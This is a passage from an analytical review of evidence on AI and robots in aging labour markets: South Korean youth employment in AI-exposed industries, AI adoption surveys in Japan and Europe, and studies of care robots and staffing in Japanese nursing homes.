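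Less is known about temporary and part-time workers. The German sample of individuals includes only people who had held their job for at least two years, which excludes many on short contracts. When Dauth and colleagues added very low-paid part-time jobs to their regional analysis, their main results did not change.

In Japan, long-term employment mainly protects regular staff at large companies. A company can let non-regular workers' contracts expire without breaking its commitment to regular staff. Adachi and colleagues break down their main results by age, sex and education but not by type of contract, so these results cannot show whether companies did this.

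### AI and young workers in South Korea

Recent evidence on AI also shows fewer jobs for young people. The Bank of Korea's *人工智能扩散与青年就业* (2025), a study of AI and youth employment, used national pension records and found that the number of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000 over three years. Of those losses, 208,000 were in industries highly exposed to AI.

An update in August 2026 showed that the decline had continued. Young people held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than four years earlier, and 94% of the decrease was in highly exposed industries such as programming, publishing and professional services (IANS, *AI exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment*, 2026). People in their fifties held 230,000 more jobs, and three quarters of that increase was in exposed industries.

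South Korea's young population is shrinking, which would reduce youth employment even without AI. In Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder*, Oh Samil, who led the 2025 study, accepts that this explains part of the decline but points out that the decline is concentrated in industries exposed to AI. This is a good argument because, if population were the only cause, industries should have lost young workers roughly in proportion to how many they employed.

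The increase among people in their fifties is weaker evidence. An accountant who turns 50 while in the same job adds one job to that age group, even though nobody has hired an older worker. An employee who turns 30 is no longer counted in the youth figures but still works at the firm. So when hiring slows, employment falls among young people and rises among people in their fifties, as reported, even if no employee leaves.

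Data on new hires avoid this problem. Young people's share of new hires fell from 36.9% in 2014–2019 to 29.3% in 2024–2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026). Population decline also affects this share, and the Bank of Korea noted that AI had not significantly changed most major employment indicators.

Industries exposed to AI may not be using it, so a slump in the technology industry could produce a similar pattern. The losses are also less concentrated in other data. The Korea Times (2026) reported that employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by more than 191,000 in the year to the latest monthly figures. The information and communications sector and professional services together accounted for 51% of the fall, which is a large share for two sectors but leaves almost half of the decline elsewhere.

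The Bank of Korea's explanation, as summarized by MLex (2025), is that AI can fairly easily replace the codified tasks of inexperienced workers, while it complements work that needs experience or social skills. This is compatible with the field evidence that generative AI helps less experienced workers most. If AI lets one junior programmer do the work of two, a firm may value each junior more and still hire fewer of them.

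In *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*, Aum and Shin (2025) studied South Korean regions from 2017 to 2019, before generative AI spread. In regions more exposed to AI, employment fell among people with at least some college education and rose almost as much among those with less education. The losses were larger for women than for men and were mainly in services outside IT. Robots, by contrast, had mostly affected less-educated men in factories. Because the study covers a short period and uses no instrumental variable, its evidence on which workers were affected is stronger than its evidence that AI was the cause.

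Company-level data are more favorable to AI. The South Korean research that found slower employment growth at companies with robots found faster employment growth at companies with AI, although real wages at the companies with AI grew more slowly. Growing companies may simply be more likely to adopt AI. A company can also add staff overall while hiring fewer beginners.

As in German factories, existing staff in South Korea mostly keep their jobs, while newcomers find fewer openings. Young Germans could respond to robots by going to university and taking service jobs, but young South Koreans are now finding fewer openings in programming and professional services, the kinds of jobs a university education leads to. An aging country can therefore have a labor shortage and too few openings for its young people at the same time, because unfilled posts in factories or nursing homes are little help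 to a graduate who trained as a programmer.

Japan may not follow South Korea, because Japan's information and communications sector was very short of workers in 2024. Japanese companies that expect to keep employees for decades also have more reason to hire and train beginners, even if AI can already do a beginner's first tasks.

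## Surveys of AI use in aging economies

Japanese workers use AI less than workers in other rich countries, even though Japan has the oldest population of any large country and record labor shortages. One reason is that Japan is short of builders, care workers and restaurant staff, whose jobs AI software mostly can't do. That doesn't explain why Japanese banks and insurers also use AI less than foreign ones.

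### The gap in 2024

The most detailed comparison is the OECD's *AI use in the Japanese workplace*, which combines two surveys that share many questions. In early 2022, the OECD surveyed 5,334 workers in manufacturing and in finance and insurance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In June 2024, the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, a government research body, surveyed 22,000 workers in all sectors, including 5,440 in those two sectors, choosing respondents to match the 2020 census.

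Both surveys defined AI broadly, as whatever lets computers and machines do tasks that typically require human intelligence. Workers counted as users if their company used AI and they had any contact with it at work, including managing people who worked with it.

| Share of employees | Japan, 2024 | Average of the seven other countries, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance: company uses AI | 26.5% | 60.4% |
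| Finance: employee uses AI | 17.8% | 42.4% |
| Manufacturing: company uses AI | 14.5% | 44.1% |
| Manufacturing: employee uses AI | 8.9% | 29.3% |

The Japanese workers answered more than two years later, after ChatGPT appeared, so the true gap in 2024 was probably wider. But workers who didn't know whether their company used AI counted as non-users. If Japanese workers are more likely to say they don't know, as they were in a later survey, that exaggerates the gap, though this seems unlikely to explain differences this large.

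Across all Japanese sectors, 8.4% of employees used AI at work and 6.4% used generative AI.

### Breadth and depth

By 2026 Japan seemed to have nearly caught up. *企業等におけるAI利用の進展* (2026), part of a white paper from Japan's communications ministry (総務省), reports that 86.4% of Japanese firms used generative AI for at least one task, compared with 90.9% in the United States, 91.6% in Germany and 98.1% in China. A year earlier Japan's figure was 55.2%, then 35 points below Germany's.

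Only 16% of Japanese companies in a Reuters poll had deployed AI company-wide, according to Allwork.Space's *Poll Finds Japan's AI Ambitions Outpace Corporate Adoption* (2026). About 60% used it in some parts of the company or in other limited ways, 18% had not decided whether to introduce it, and 6% were not considering it. A manager at a wholesaler said the whole company had started using AI, but only for tasks such as writing documents.

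The two results are compatible. The 86.4% is the share of companies with any AI use, whether by one employee or all of them. The 16% is closer to a measure of how widely employees use AI within companies. If 86 of 100 equally large companies use AI, and a fifth of the staff in each of those 86 use it, only about 17% of all workers use AI.

Figures from other surveys of Japan vary widely. HCAMag's *AI use at Japanese companies surges* reports on surveys by the Finance Ministry and the job site Indeed. Washinmura's *34.5% of Companies Utilize Generative AI* (2026) covers one by Teikoku Databank, a credit research company. 入谷's *「企業IT利活用動向調査2026」から見る日本企業のDX、AI活用、ランサムウェア被害の実態* (2026) analyzes a survey of more than 1,100 companies.

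| Survey | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communications ministry, 2026 white paper | Generative AI for at least one task | 86.4% of companies |
| Reuters, August 2026 | AI in at least part of the company | about 76% of companies |
| Finance Ministry | AI in business operations | 75% of companies |
| 入谷, January 2026 | AI at the level of the business | 36% of companies |
| Teikoku Databank, March 2026 | Generative AI in operations | 34.5% of companies |
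| Indeed | AI at work at least once a month | 18% of employees |
| Reuters, August 2026 | AI company-wide | 16% of companies |
| Labour institute, June 2024 | Any contact with AI at work | 8.4% of employees |

The choice of respondents matters as much as the definition. The ministry's 86.4% leaves out the 7.4% of Japanese respondents who didn't know their company's policy on generative AI. Counting them as non-users would lower the figure to 80%. In each of the other countries, only 0.3% didn't know. The ministry's breakdown by company size implies that about two thirds of the Japanese answers came from large companies. Teikoku Databank's survey of 10,312 businesses included many small ones. It found that 63.6% of companies with over 1,000 employees used generative AI, compared with 29.6% of those with five or fewer, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency.

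German data show a similar discrepancy. In the ministry's survey, 91.6% of German companies used generative AI, but Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), using a large panel of German workplaces, found that only 24% of them used it in 2025. The ministry's figures are a poor guide to how many companies use AI, but they are more useful for comparing countries, provided that the samples lean equally toward large, technically minded companies in each one. Teikoku Databank's figure for Japan is higher than Friedrich and Kagerl's for Germany, which makes Japan's lag in breadth less certain than its lag in depth. It doesn't show that Japan is ahead, because the Japanese figure is more recent and German use was growing quickly.

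The ministry's survey found large differences between countries in how deeply companies use generative AI. Among companies that don't ban it, 27.0% in Japan had no organized effort to change their work with it, compared with 4.9% in Germany, 2.6% in China and 1.4% in the United States. Among companies with such an effort, only about a quarter in Japan had connected generative AI to their own data, compared with more than half in each of the other countries. However, about 21% of companies in both Japan and Germany reported a company-wide effort to transform the business.

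For an aging workforce, how thoroughly companies build AI into their work matters more than how widely they use it. A chatbot that writes up meetings may save each clerk half an hour a day, but the company still needs someone in each post unless it reorganizes the work. For any given type of work, at most 12% of the Japanese respondents said their company had rebuilt the process around AI.

Japanese companies are also no more likely than others to expect AI to ease staff shortages. About 27% expected this, compared with 25% in the United States, 28% in Germany and 38% in China. Only 16% expected AI to help pass on skills and know-how, the lowest share of the four countries, although many experienced workers in Japan are close to retirement. The air conditioner maker Daikin is an exception. It expects to have fewer veteran engineers, so it developed an AI system that checks video from cameras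 worn by its service engineers and alerts them to missed steps in an inspection or repair.

### Shortages in the wrong jobs

Aging does seem to contribute to Japan's labor shortages, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Four estimates in an IMF paper by Asao and colleagues all have the same direction. In the most precise one, a sector with 10 percentage points fewer workers aged 15 to 34 had a net share of understaffed firms 2.2 points higher five years later. Two other versions gave 1.7 and 11 points, and a fourth, which used the share of workers aged 55 and over, gave 16. These last three estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and two of them rest on just 66 observations.

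The IMF paper also finds that between 2002 and 2022, Japanese industries with a smaller share of workers under 35 had more software per person. Asao and colleagues suggest that aging may have accelerated automation, which would contrast with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that aging countries don't import more computers. But the result is a simple correlation, and software spread as the workforce aged, so neither may have caused the other. The data also cover all kinds of software, including payroll systems, and end in the year ChatGPT appeared.

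For AI, Asao and colleagues had no data on actual use, so they estimated its potential. They sorted occupations into three groups:

- Low exposure: AI can do little of the work, as in personal care.
- High exposure and high complementarity: AI is more likely to help the worker than replace them, as with surgeons and judges.
- High exposure and low complementarity: AI is more likely to replace the worker, as with clerks and telemarketers.

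Japan has a larger share of workers with low exposure to AI than the other G7 countries. Asao and colleagues attribute this to Japan's many service workers, and think population aging may be why there are so many. If so, aging can reduce a country's use of AI software, because older people need more care and a growing share of the workforce then does jobs that the software can't do.

AI might still free many Japanese office workers for other jobs. Japan has a larger share of workers in the third group than the United States or Germany, and some forecasts expect a surplus of clerks. But moving these workers to where they are needed would be difficult. Asao and colleagues measured how different the skills of two occupations are, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The distance between the tasks of professionals and cleaners was 0.99. Fewer than 20% of the people who moved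 into highly exposed occupations came from occupations with low exposure.

These estimates will become outdated quickly because they rely on exposure measures from 2021 and 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. Capable AI-controlled robots would most affect the jobs that these measures rate as least exposed. Asao and colleagues acknowledge that further progress could make AI more useful in occupations with many older workers.

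Actual use in 2024 matched the estimates fairly well. According to the OECD, 38% of managers of computer services and 31% of finance professionals in Japan used AI, but only 2.7% of truck and bus drivers, 2.1% of construction and mining laborers, 1.2% of care workers in health services and 0.8% of cleaners. Companies reported the worst labor shortages in construction and in hotels and restaurants. Hotels and restaurants had the lowest AI use of any sector, at 4.1%.

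This mismatch explains why a country with a severe shortage may still use little AI, but not why only 18% of Japanese finance workers used AI, compared with 42% elsewhere. Finance has many jobs that are highly exposed to AI in every country.

### Do companies short of staff use more AI?

The Japanese survey also allows a comparison of companies within one country, because it asked workers whether their company had too few staff, too many or the right number. The OECD then compared workers of the same age, education, income and occupation, at companies of the same size, sector and region:

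| Staffing at the worker's company | AI use compared with "appropriate" staffing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Severe shortage | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Mild shortage | +1.5 |
| Mild surplus | +2.5 |
| Severe surplus | −0.4 (not significant) |

The OECD emphasizes the result for mild labor shortages and offers two possible explanations for why there was none for severe shortages. AI may already have turned some severe shortages into mild ones, or companies that are very short of people may find it harder to introduce AI. The survey gives some support to the second explanation. People who worked longer hours generally used AI more, but those who worked 60 hours or more a week did not use it significantly more than part-timers. People working such long hours may have had no time to learn it.

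Neither explanation easily accounts for the result for mild surpluses. If shortages encouraged the use of AI, companies with spare staff should use less of it, but their workers used it at least as much. AI may have created some of the surpluses by reducing the work to be done, or well-run companies may both monitor their staffing closely and adopt new technology early. The differences are small, and the survey offers little evidence that shortages lead companies to use AI.

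*Nutzung und Verwendung von KI* (Gasparro and Wiemann, 2026) found that AI use in the German state of Baden-Württemberg was most clearly linked to exporting and to having a works council. Neither measures staff shortages, and exporting might instead explain the link between aging and the use of industrial robots.

Where AI is used within Japan doesn't suggest a response to aging either. In 2024, 13.8% of employees used AI in Tokyo, which has a relatively young population, compared with 2.5% in Shimane, a rural prefecture with one of the oldest populations. The OECD attributes most of the regional differences to the kinds of companies in each region. After it controlled for workers' characteristics, only the region around Tokyo still stood out.

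### Skills and cheap labor

Japanese companies most often cite a lack of people who understand AI as an obstacle to using it. In a 2024 survey by a government agency, cited by the OECD, 62.4% of companies that used AI or might adopt it gave this answer, up from 49.7% in the previous edition. They were particularly short of employees with both workplace experience and a basic knowledge of AI. Other common answers were that people in the company didn't understand AI well (47.0%) and that its benefits were uncertain (41.9%).

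A labor shortage can therefore slow the use of AI if the missing workers are the ones who would introduce it. Rude similarly argues that a shortage of skilled people reduces the need for automation equipment. People with specialized AI skills make up only about 1% of the workforce in OECD countries, according to *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026), so Japan isn't unusual in lacking them. But small Japanese firms were significantly more likely than small firms in other countries to say that a lack of skills kept them from using generative AI.

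Unfamiliarity with AI seems to limit its use more than opposition does. In a 2023 survey of Japanese people who did not use generative AI at work, 28% gave no particular reason and 22% did not know how to use it, though 29% doubted the accuracy of its answers.

The OECD also suggests a cause dating from the 1990s, when personal computers and accounting software made office work more routine. Many Japanese companies hired inexpensive non-regular workers to do this work and invested less in further technology. Non-regular workers grew from about a quarter of employees in 2000 to 34.8% in 2024. Companies with little experience of investing in IT now have fewer people who can introduce AI and less usable data.

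Aging may have added to this supply of inexpensive labor, because most Japanese companies can move employees to non-regular contracts at 60. A company that can rehire its retiring bookkeeper for less has little reason to automate bookkeeping. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the inference from economic theory that aging does not necessarily favor office AI.

### Age of workers and managers

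Younger people use AI more in every country with comparable data. The table shows the percentage of people who had ever used generative AI, at work or at home. The figures come from *個人におけるAI利用* (2026), another chapter of 総務省's white paper.

| Age | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 92 | 82 | 98 | 96 |
| 20–29 | 78 | 91 | 94 | 98 |
| 30–39 | 56 | 88 | 89 | 96 |
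| 40–49 | 49 | 80 | 74 | 96 |
| 50–59 | 44 | 63 | 54 | 89 |
| 60–69 | 34 | 51 | 45 | 87 |
| All | 59 | 76 | 76 | 94 |

Each country's total in the table is the simple average of its six age groups, so people in their sixties count as much in China as in Japan. Japan is still 17 points behind the United States and Germany. The gap in this survey therefore does not simply reflect Japan's larger share of old people.

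The gap is also widest in the middle of working life. Japanese people in their thirties are 32 points behind Germans of the same age, compared with 12 points for those in their sixties. The survey, reported in *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026), covered 1,236 people in Japan and 624 in each of the other countries. Each foreign age group therefore has only about 100 people, so small differences between groups mean little, but a 32-point gap is far too large to be chance. The researchers recruited people from online panels, which probably exaggerates use among older people, perhaps most of all in China.

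Age also makes only a modest difference among Japanese workers after controlling for other characteristics. In 2024, AI use was 5.8 percentage points higher among workers aged 15 to 24 than among similar workers aged 35 to 49, and 3.3 points higher among those aged 25 to 34. It was 1.8 points lower among those aged 50 to 64 and 1.6 points lower among those 65 and over. If half the workforce were over 50 and all of them started using AI as much as those aged 35 to 49, the share of workers using it would rise by less than one percentage point, compared with a gap of over 20 points between Japan and other countries.

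This calculation leaves out the possibility that older managers discourage everyone from using AI. Evidence on managers' age is scarce. Friedrich and Kagerl found that generative AI is most common in large workplaces, new workplaces and knowledge-intensive services. New companies may have younger managers, but they also have fewer old systems to replace, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of managers' age. In Japan, managers as a group are among the heaviest users of AI, with a rate about 5 points above that of otherwise similar clerks.

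Older workers may also get less from AI when they do use it. On average, 36% of AI users in Japan said it had improved their performance or working conditions, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Japan*. Older and non-regular workers were less likely to benefit or to receive training. The age gap may shrink as today's young users grow older, if they keep up with new tools.

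One result suggests that aging could increase AI use. Japanese employees who look after a relative in need of long-term care were 7 percentage points more likely to use AI at work than similar employees without caring duties. Carers may use AI to save time, and an older population would have more of them. But the result may partly reflect careless answers, because people who tick "yes" throughout an online survey would report both caring for a relative and using AI. Careless answers could also help explain why workers with disabilities, another small group, reported unusually high use.

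### Europe and South Korea

Official European figures show no obvious link between the age of a country's population and its use of AI. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with at least 10 employees used AI, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The shares were highest in Denmark (42%), Finland (37.8%) and Sweden (35%), and lowest in Romania (5.2%), Poland (8.4%) and Bulgaria (8.5%). Italy, which has the oldest population of the EU's large countries, was below average at 16.4%, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The ranking follows income more closely than age, but it is weak evidence without the kind of controls that Acemoglu and Restrepo used for robots.

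The EU average for AI use was 8.1% in 2023 and more than doubled over the next two years. The age of the workforce barely changed in that time, so better and cheaper AI must explain nearly all of the increase. Aging could still affect which countries and companies adopt AI first.

Many European companies have not considered using AI. Statistik Austria (2026) found that 30% of Austrian companies used it in 2025, well above the EU average, but 77% of those that didn't use it had never considered it. A labor shortage can't lead a company to choose AI over a new employee if its managers have never compared the two.

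German figures vary as much as Japanese ones. *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026), by the digital industry association Bitkom, reports that 41% of companies with 20 or more employees use AI, up from 17% a year earlier. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* (Zimmermann, 2026) finds that 20% of small and medium-sized companies use it, mostly with simple tools such as text generators.

At the end of 2024, the OECD surveyed 5,232 firms with fewer than 250 employees in seven countries, including South Korea. All the firms answered the same questions, so the survey is better for comparing countries than separate national surveys are. Generative AI use was lowest in Japan, at 23.5%, and highest in Germany, at 38.7%, with South Korea in between. Japan and Germany both have some of the world's oldest populations.

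### Robots with AI

In theory, aging should encourage physical AI more than office AI. In May 2026, Reuters asked Japanese companies about robots that can judge their surroundings and choose their actions, unlike conventional industrial robots, which repeat a set sequence. About 4% were already using them, 5% planned to, 25% were considering it and the remaining 66% had no such plans, according to Allwork.Space's *One-Third Of Japanese Companies Eye AI Robots As Labor Shortages Intensify* (2026).

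In the first poll, 34% of companies were using, planning to use or considering AI robots. Three months later, 76% said they already used some form of AI. Interest in AI robots therefore doesn't exceed interest in AI software. Each poll had about 220 respondents, so the 4% represents only about nine companies.

Chatbot and robot use are hard to compare directly because a company can try a chatbot for the price of a subscription, while a robot needs a large investment and often a redesigned workspace. For each company that used AI robots, about seven were planning or considering them, so use could grow quickly if the robots become cheaper and more reliable. But many of these companies may never buy one, since considering a robot requires no commitment.

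Interest in AI robots was also much more concentrated by industry than the use of AI software. Among makers of cars and other transport equipment, 80% were using or looking into AI robots, while 94% of wholesalers had no plans for them. Of the interested companies, 71% wanted the robots for manufacturing, 19% for dangerous tasks and 11% (about eight companies) for serving customers. AI robots therefore seem likely to spread first in factories that already have many conventional robots, and only later in restaurants and hotels, where labor shortages are among the worst.

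## Robots in Japanese nursing homes: effects on staff and residents

It is harder for machines to ease a labor shortage in nursing homes than in car factories, because the work is varied, it has to be done where the residents live, and government-set fees limit what a home can spend. In Japan, the ratio of job offers to applicants in long-term care is about twice the national average. Care workers paid by the hour earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage, and 14% of those who quit gave lower back pain as a reason.

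These figures come from *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), the main study of how care robots affect staffing, which uses data from 2017. For a second study, three of the same four researchers surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022. Both studies find that homes with robots have more staff, but the evidence that robots cause the difference is much weaker.

### What care robots do

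The Japanese government defines a *care robot* as a device that senses, decides and acts to help care workers or frail residents. The table shows the main types and the share of homes that had each in 2017.

| Type | What it does | Share of homes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring device | Alerts staff when a resident gets out of bed, falls or needs help | 14.9% |
| Transfer aid | Helps staff move a resident, for example from bed to wheelchair | 7.7% |
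| Mobility aid | Helps a resident walk, use the toilet or bathe | 5.3% |
| Communication robot | Offers residents company and conversation | 2.8% |

Care workers wear some transfer aids while they lift. One example is HAL, one of two wearable models in *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots*. In *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions*, Kato, Yoshimi and colleagues (2022) tested a free-standing transfer aid called Resyone, which staff used to take three severely disabled residents to more places in and around their home. Communication robots include Zora, a small humanoid that entertains residents and encourages them to exercise.

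The most common devices are the least like a human worker. Monitoring robots are typically cameras or bed pads with sensors, and a pad acts only in the loose sense that it sends an alert. These devices save staff some of the walking from room to room to check on residents, especially at night. Transfer aids reduce the effort of lifting and sometimes remove the need for a second worker, but neither type of device can replace a whole care worker.

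### More staff in homes with robots

Eggleston and colleagues used a national survey of care providers to study 857 nonprofit nursing homes. The average home had 80 staff, including 42 care workers and 8 nurses, and about two thirds of the staff were regular employees. In 2017, 26% of the homes had at least one robot.

Homes with robots had 18% more care workers than homes without, but they were also larger and had more residents with severe needs. They were more likely to have a human resources manager and to be raising wages to keep staff. After the researchers controlled for such differences, homes with robots had between 3% and 8% more staff, depending on the type of contract. Even this comparison can be misleading, because a home may buy robots when it cannot find workers, or when its managers are unusually capable.

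The researchers therefore used government subsidies as an instrumental variable. From 2015 the central government gave Japan's 47 prefectures money to improve long-term care, and some prefectures spent part of it on robots. These prefectures typically covered half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), for the first homes that applied. The number of robots that prefectures planned to subsidize in 2017 ranged from none to about 1.2 per home and averaged 0.21. One more planned robot per home raised a home's chance of having a robot by 43 percentage points.

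The table compares the two methods. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Difference in homes with robots | Plain comparison, with controls | Using planned subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +4%* | +28% |
| Nurses | +7% | +39% |
| All staff | +6%* | +26% |
| Regular care workers | +3%* | −8%* |
| Non-regular care workers | +8%* | about double |
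| Non-regular nurses | +4%* | +78% |
| Homes that call retention a problem, in percentage points | −2* | −26 |

All of the increase in the last column is among non-regular staff. The researchers read these percentages directly from an equation in logarithms, a method that is accurate only for small effects. An exact conversion gives 32% more care workers, 47% more nurses and nearly three times as many non-regular care workers.

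These effects are very large given that the subsidies mainly bought monitoring devices and transfer aids. The average home had about 12 non-regular care workers, so doubling that number means hiring about 12 more, apparently because of one or two devices for which the prefecture paid at most $1,000 each. About a third of homes called retention a problem, so a fall of 26 percentage points would remove most of the problem. The 95% confidence interval for that fall is wide, from about 2 to 50 points.

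### Why the two methods disagree

An instrumental variable estimate here divides the difference in staffing between prefectures by the difference in robot adoption. Suppose one prefecture plans 0.5 more robots per home than another. By the estimate above, its homes are about 21 percentage points more likely to have a robot. If they also have 6% more care workers, and robots are the only reason, then each home that got a robot because of the plan must have gained about 6 / 0.21, or 28%, more care workers. If the 6% difference has some other cause, the division magnifies that error by the same factor.

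Eggleston and colleagues suggest that the plain comparison underestimates how much robots increase staffing because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy them. Such homes start with fewer workers, which hides the gain from robots. This is plausible, but the initial shortfall would have to be very large. Without robots, these homes would have to employ roughly a fifth fewer care workers than similar homes, even after the researchers control for how severe managers nearby say the labor shortage is.

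The other possibility is that the instrument is flawed. The best argument in the instrument's favor is that none of about 20 prefectural characteristics, including unemployment, wages and the ratio of job openings to applicants, clearly predicted which prefectures offered subsidies. But with only 47 prefectures, a test of so many characteristics would detect only very strong links.

The appendix to Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues' working-paper version, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2026), gives two reasons for doubt. One is that the planned number of robots partly reflects how much nursing homes already wanted them. Municipalities ask the homes whether they intend to adopt robots, then send a plan based on the answers to the prefecture, which combines the plans and submits them to the central government. A prefecture with many ambitious, well-managed homes would plan more robots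 and might also have more staff per resident even without them.

The other reason is how much the result depends on the control variables:

| Controls included | Estimated effect on care workers | Regular | Non-regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.47* | −0.52* | −0.21* |
| Prefecture | −0.11* | −0.29* | +0.57 |
| Also fixed features of the home, such as location and type | −0.05* | −0.49 | +0.94 |
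| Also number of residents at each level of need | +0.28 | −0.19* | +1.42 |
| All controls | +0.28 | −0.08* | +1.06 |

The estimates are in logarithms, so +0.28 is the 28% in the main results, and an asterisk again means not significant at the 5% level. The estimated total effect on care workers rises from −0.05 to +0.28 when the researchers control for the number of residents and how much care they need. This control is sensible because a home with more residents needs more staff. But if the subsidies were as good as random, they would be unrelated to the number of residents, and adding the control would make the estimate more precise without changing it much. The large change implies that homes in prefectures with generous plans had fewer or less dependent residents than otherwise similar homes elsewhere. That could be chance, given how few prefectures there are, but the main result still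 depends on adjusting correctly for the difference.

The finding of a shift toward non-regular staff is more reliable. With controls for prefectural characteristics, the estimate for non-regular care workers is clearly positive in every version of the analysis, and the estimate for regular care workers is always negative but usually not statistically significant.

Earlier results from the same 2017 data also give more support to the shift than to the overall increase. Stanford HAI's *The Impact of Robots on Staffing in Nursing Homes* (2020), an announcement of a talk by two of the researchers, reported "little causal impact on overall staffing or wages", more hours from non-regular nurses and higher turnover among regular care workers. The overall increase appeared in the next version, in 2021. A result that appears only with some methods deserves less confidence, though researchers often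 have good reasons to change their methods between drafts.

Other checks in the appendix do support the increase. Using the plans for 2016 instead of 2017 gives 32% more care workers, and leaving out homes for short-term rehabilitation gives 33%. Neither check removes the influence of the homes' own wishes on the plans. The researchers tried to repeat the analysis for 2018, but by then subsidies had spread to so many prefectures that the instrument was too weak to use.

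Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) says the study compared staffing "trends", which overstates the evidence. The survey uses a new sample every year, so the researchers could not track how staffing changed in individual homes after they bought robots.

### The missing result on nurses' pay

The abstract of Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka's *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021) reports that robots also lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses. The 2026 journal version gives no estimate of the effect on wages and reports only that pay was similar in homes with and without robots.

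The appendix to the May 2026 working paper still estimates that robots lowered nurses' monthly wages by 0.27 log points, or about 24%, which would be roughly 80,000 yen a month for the average nurse. The estimate is clearly different from zero, and it changes little across sets of controls that include prefectural characteristics. By that standard, it is more robust than the estimated increase in care workers. Care workers' monthly wages did not clearly change.

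The researchers suggest that monitoring devices let nurses work fewer night shifts, which would reduce their pay and perhaps improve their lives. This can't be checked with the 2017 survey, which has no data on hours. A quarter of a month's pay is a lot to attribute to fewer night shifts, and the plain comparison shows almost no difference in nurses' monthly wages. If these are reasons to doubt the wage estimate, they are also reasons to doubt the staffing estimates, because both depend on the same instrumental variable.

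### Homes surveyed in 2020 and 2022

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) surveyed Japanese nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, published in *Labour Economics* in 2025. They asked how many robots of each type a home had, and in 2022 also how much of each task the robots did. With two surveys, they could relate changes in robots to changes in staffing. They had no instrumental variable, so their results are associations.

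The associations with staffing are positive but much smaller than in the 2017 study. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that 10% more robots was associated with 0.24% more staff and about 0.3% more caregivers. Homes had an average of 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with 3% more caregivers, or about 1.2 people. At that rate, an increase from one monitoring robot to eight (three doublings) would be associated with about 9% more caregivers. The 2017 study compares having any robot with having none, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but 9% is much closer to that study's plain comparison than to its 28% figure.

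The increase was again strongest among non-regular staff, and fewer employees quit in homes that added robots. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports a 3% decrease in full-time care workers. According to the University of Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute, robots were associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced employees and less demand for experienced ones. Robots may therefore ease a labor shortage partly by letting homes employ people they would not have hired before.

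As homes added robots for communication, mobility or transfers, the robots did a larger share of the task they were built for. Care workers shifted their effort toward what Lee and colleagues call "human touch" tasks. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* describes a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. After caregivers had used transfer equipment for a long time, they spoke to the resident more often, and both smiled more.

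Residents in homes with more robots also had fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying too long in one position, and staff restrained them less often. ITIF reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer falls at night, but does not say how many additional robots these figures are based on. It also attributes the reductions to the robots, which goes further than the study does. The robots may not be the cause, because a home that starts to take quality more seriously might buy sensors, turn its residents more often and stop using restraints in the same year.

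Mobility robots, by contrast, were associated with more falls. The researchers suggest that frail residents can get into difficulty when they use new technology to move around. Residents who never leave bed rarely fall, so some of the additional falls may result from residents moving more independently. Whether the robots benefit residents overall depends on how serious the falls are and how much more the residents can do.

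Growth could also explain several of the results. Monitoring and transfer robots were associated with more residents, more revenue and longer waiting lists. A home that opens a new wing needs more sensors and more caregivers, even if the sensors have no effect on staffing. The pandemic, which began between the two surveys, also changed staffing, though the researchers accounted for this in their analysis.

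### How a labor-saving device can add staff

A nursing home that saves labor may still end up with more staff, whereas a factory that does so can produce the same output with fewer workers. Imperfect data would explain only part of such an increase.

Robots could raise staffing most directly by improving retention. A home that hires 6 care workers a year and loses 15% of its staff a year settles at 40 workers, where departures equal hires. If robots make the work less painful and the loss rate falls to 12%, the home eventually settles at 50 with the same hiring, but after two years it would have only about 42. Subsidies for robots began in 2015, so better retention alone is unlikely to have raised staffing by 28% as early as 2017. The 2017 data also do not show clearly lower turnover. Eggleston and colleagues estimate that robots reduced the share of care workers leaving each year by 4 percentage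 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

Robots could also make it easier to divide a job between several people. A new part-timer does not know which residents tend to get up at night, but a sensor can alert them when one does. A transfer aid lets someone do lifting that would otherwise be too hard on their back. If a home replaces three full-time care workers with six half-time ones, it has three more employees and the same number of working hours. The study's central estimates do not fit this explanation perfectly, because they imply a loss of about 2 regular care workers and a gain of about 12 non-regular ones. Total hours would then stay the same only if each newcomer worked about seven hours a week. But the estimate for regular workers is imprecise. If the true loss were 8, which the data allow, total hours would stay the same with each newcomer working about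 27 hours a week.

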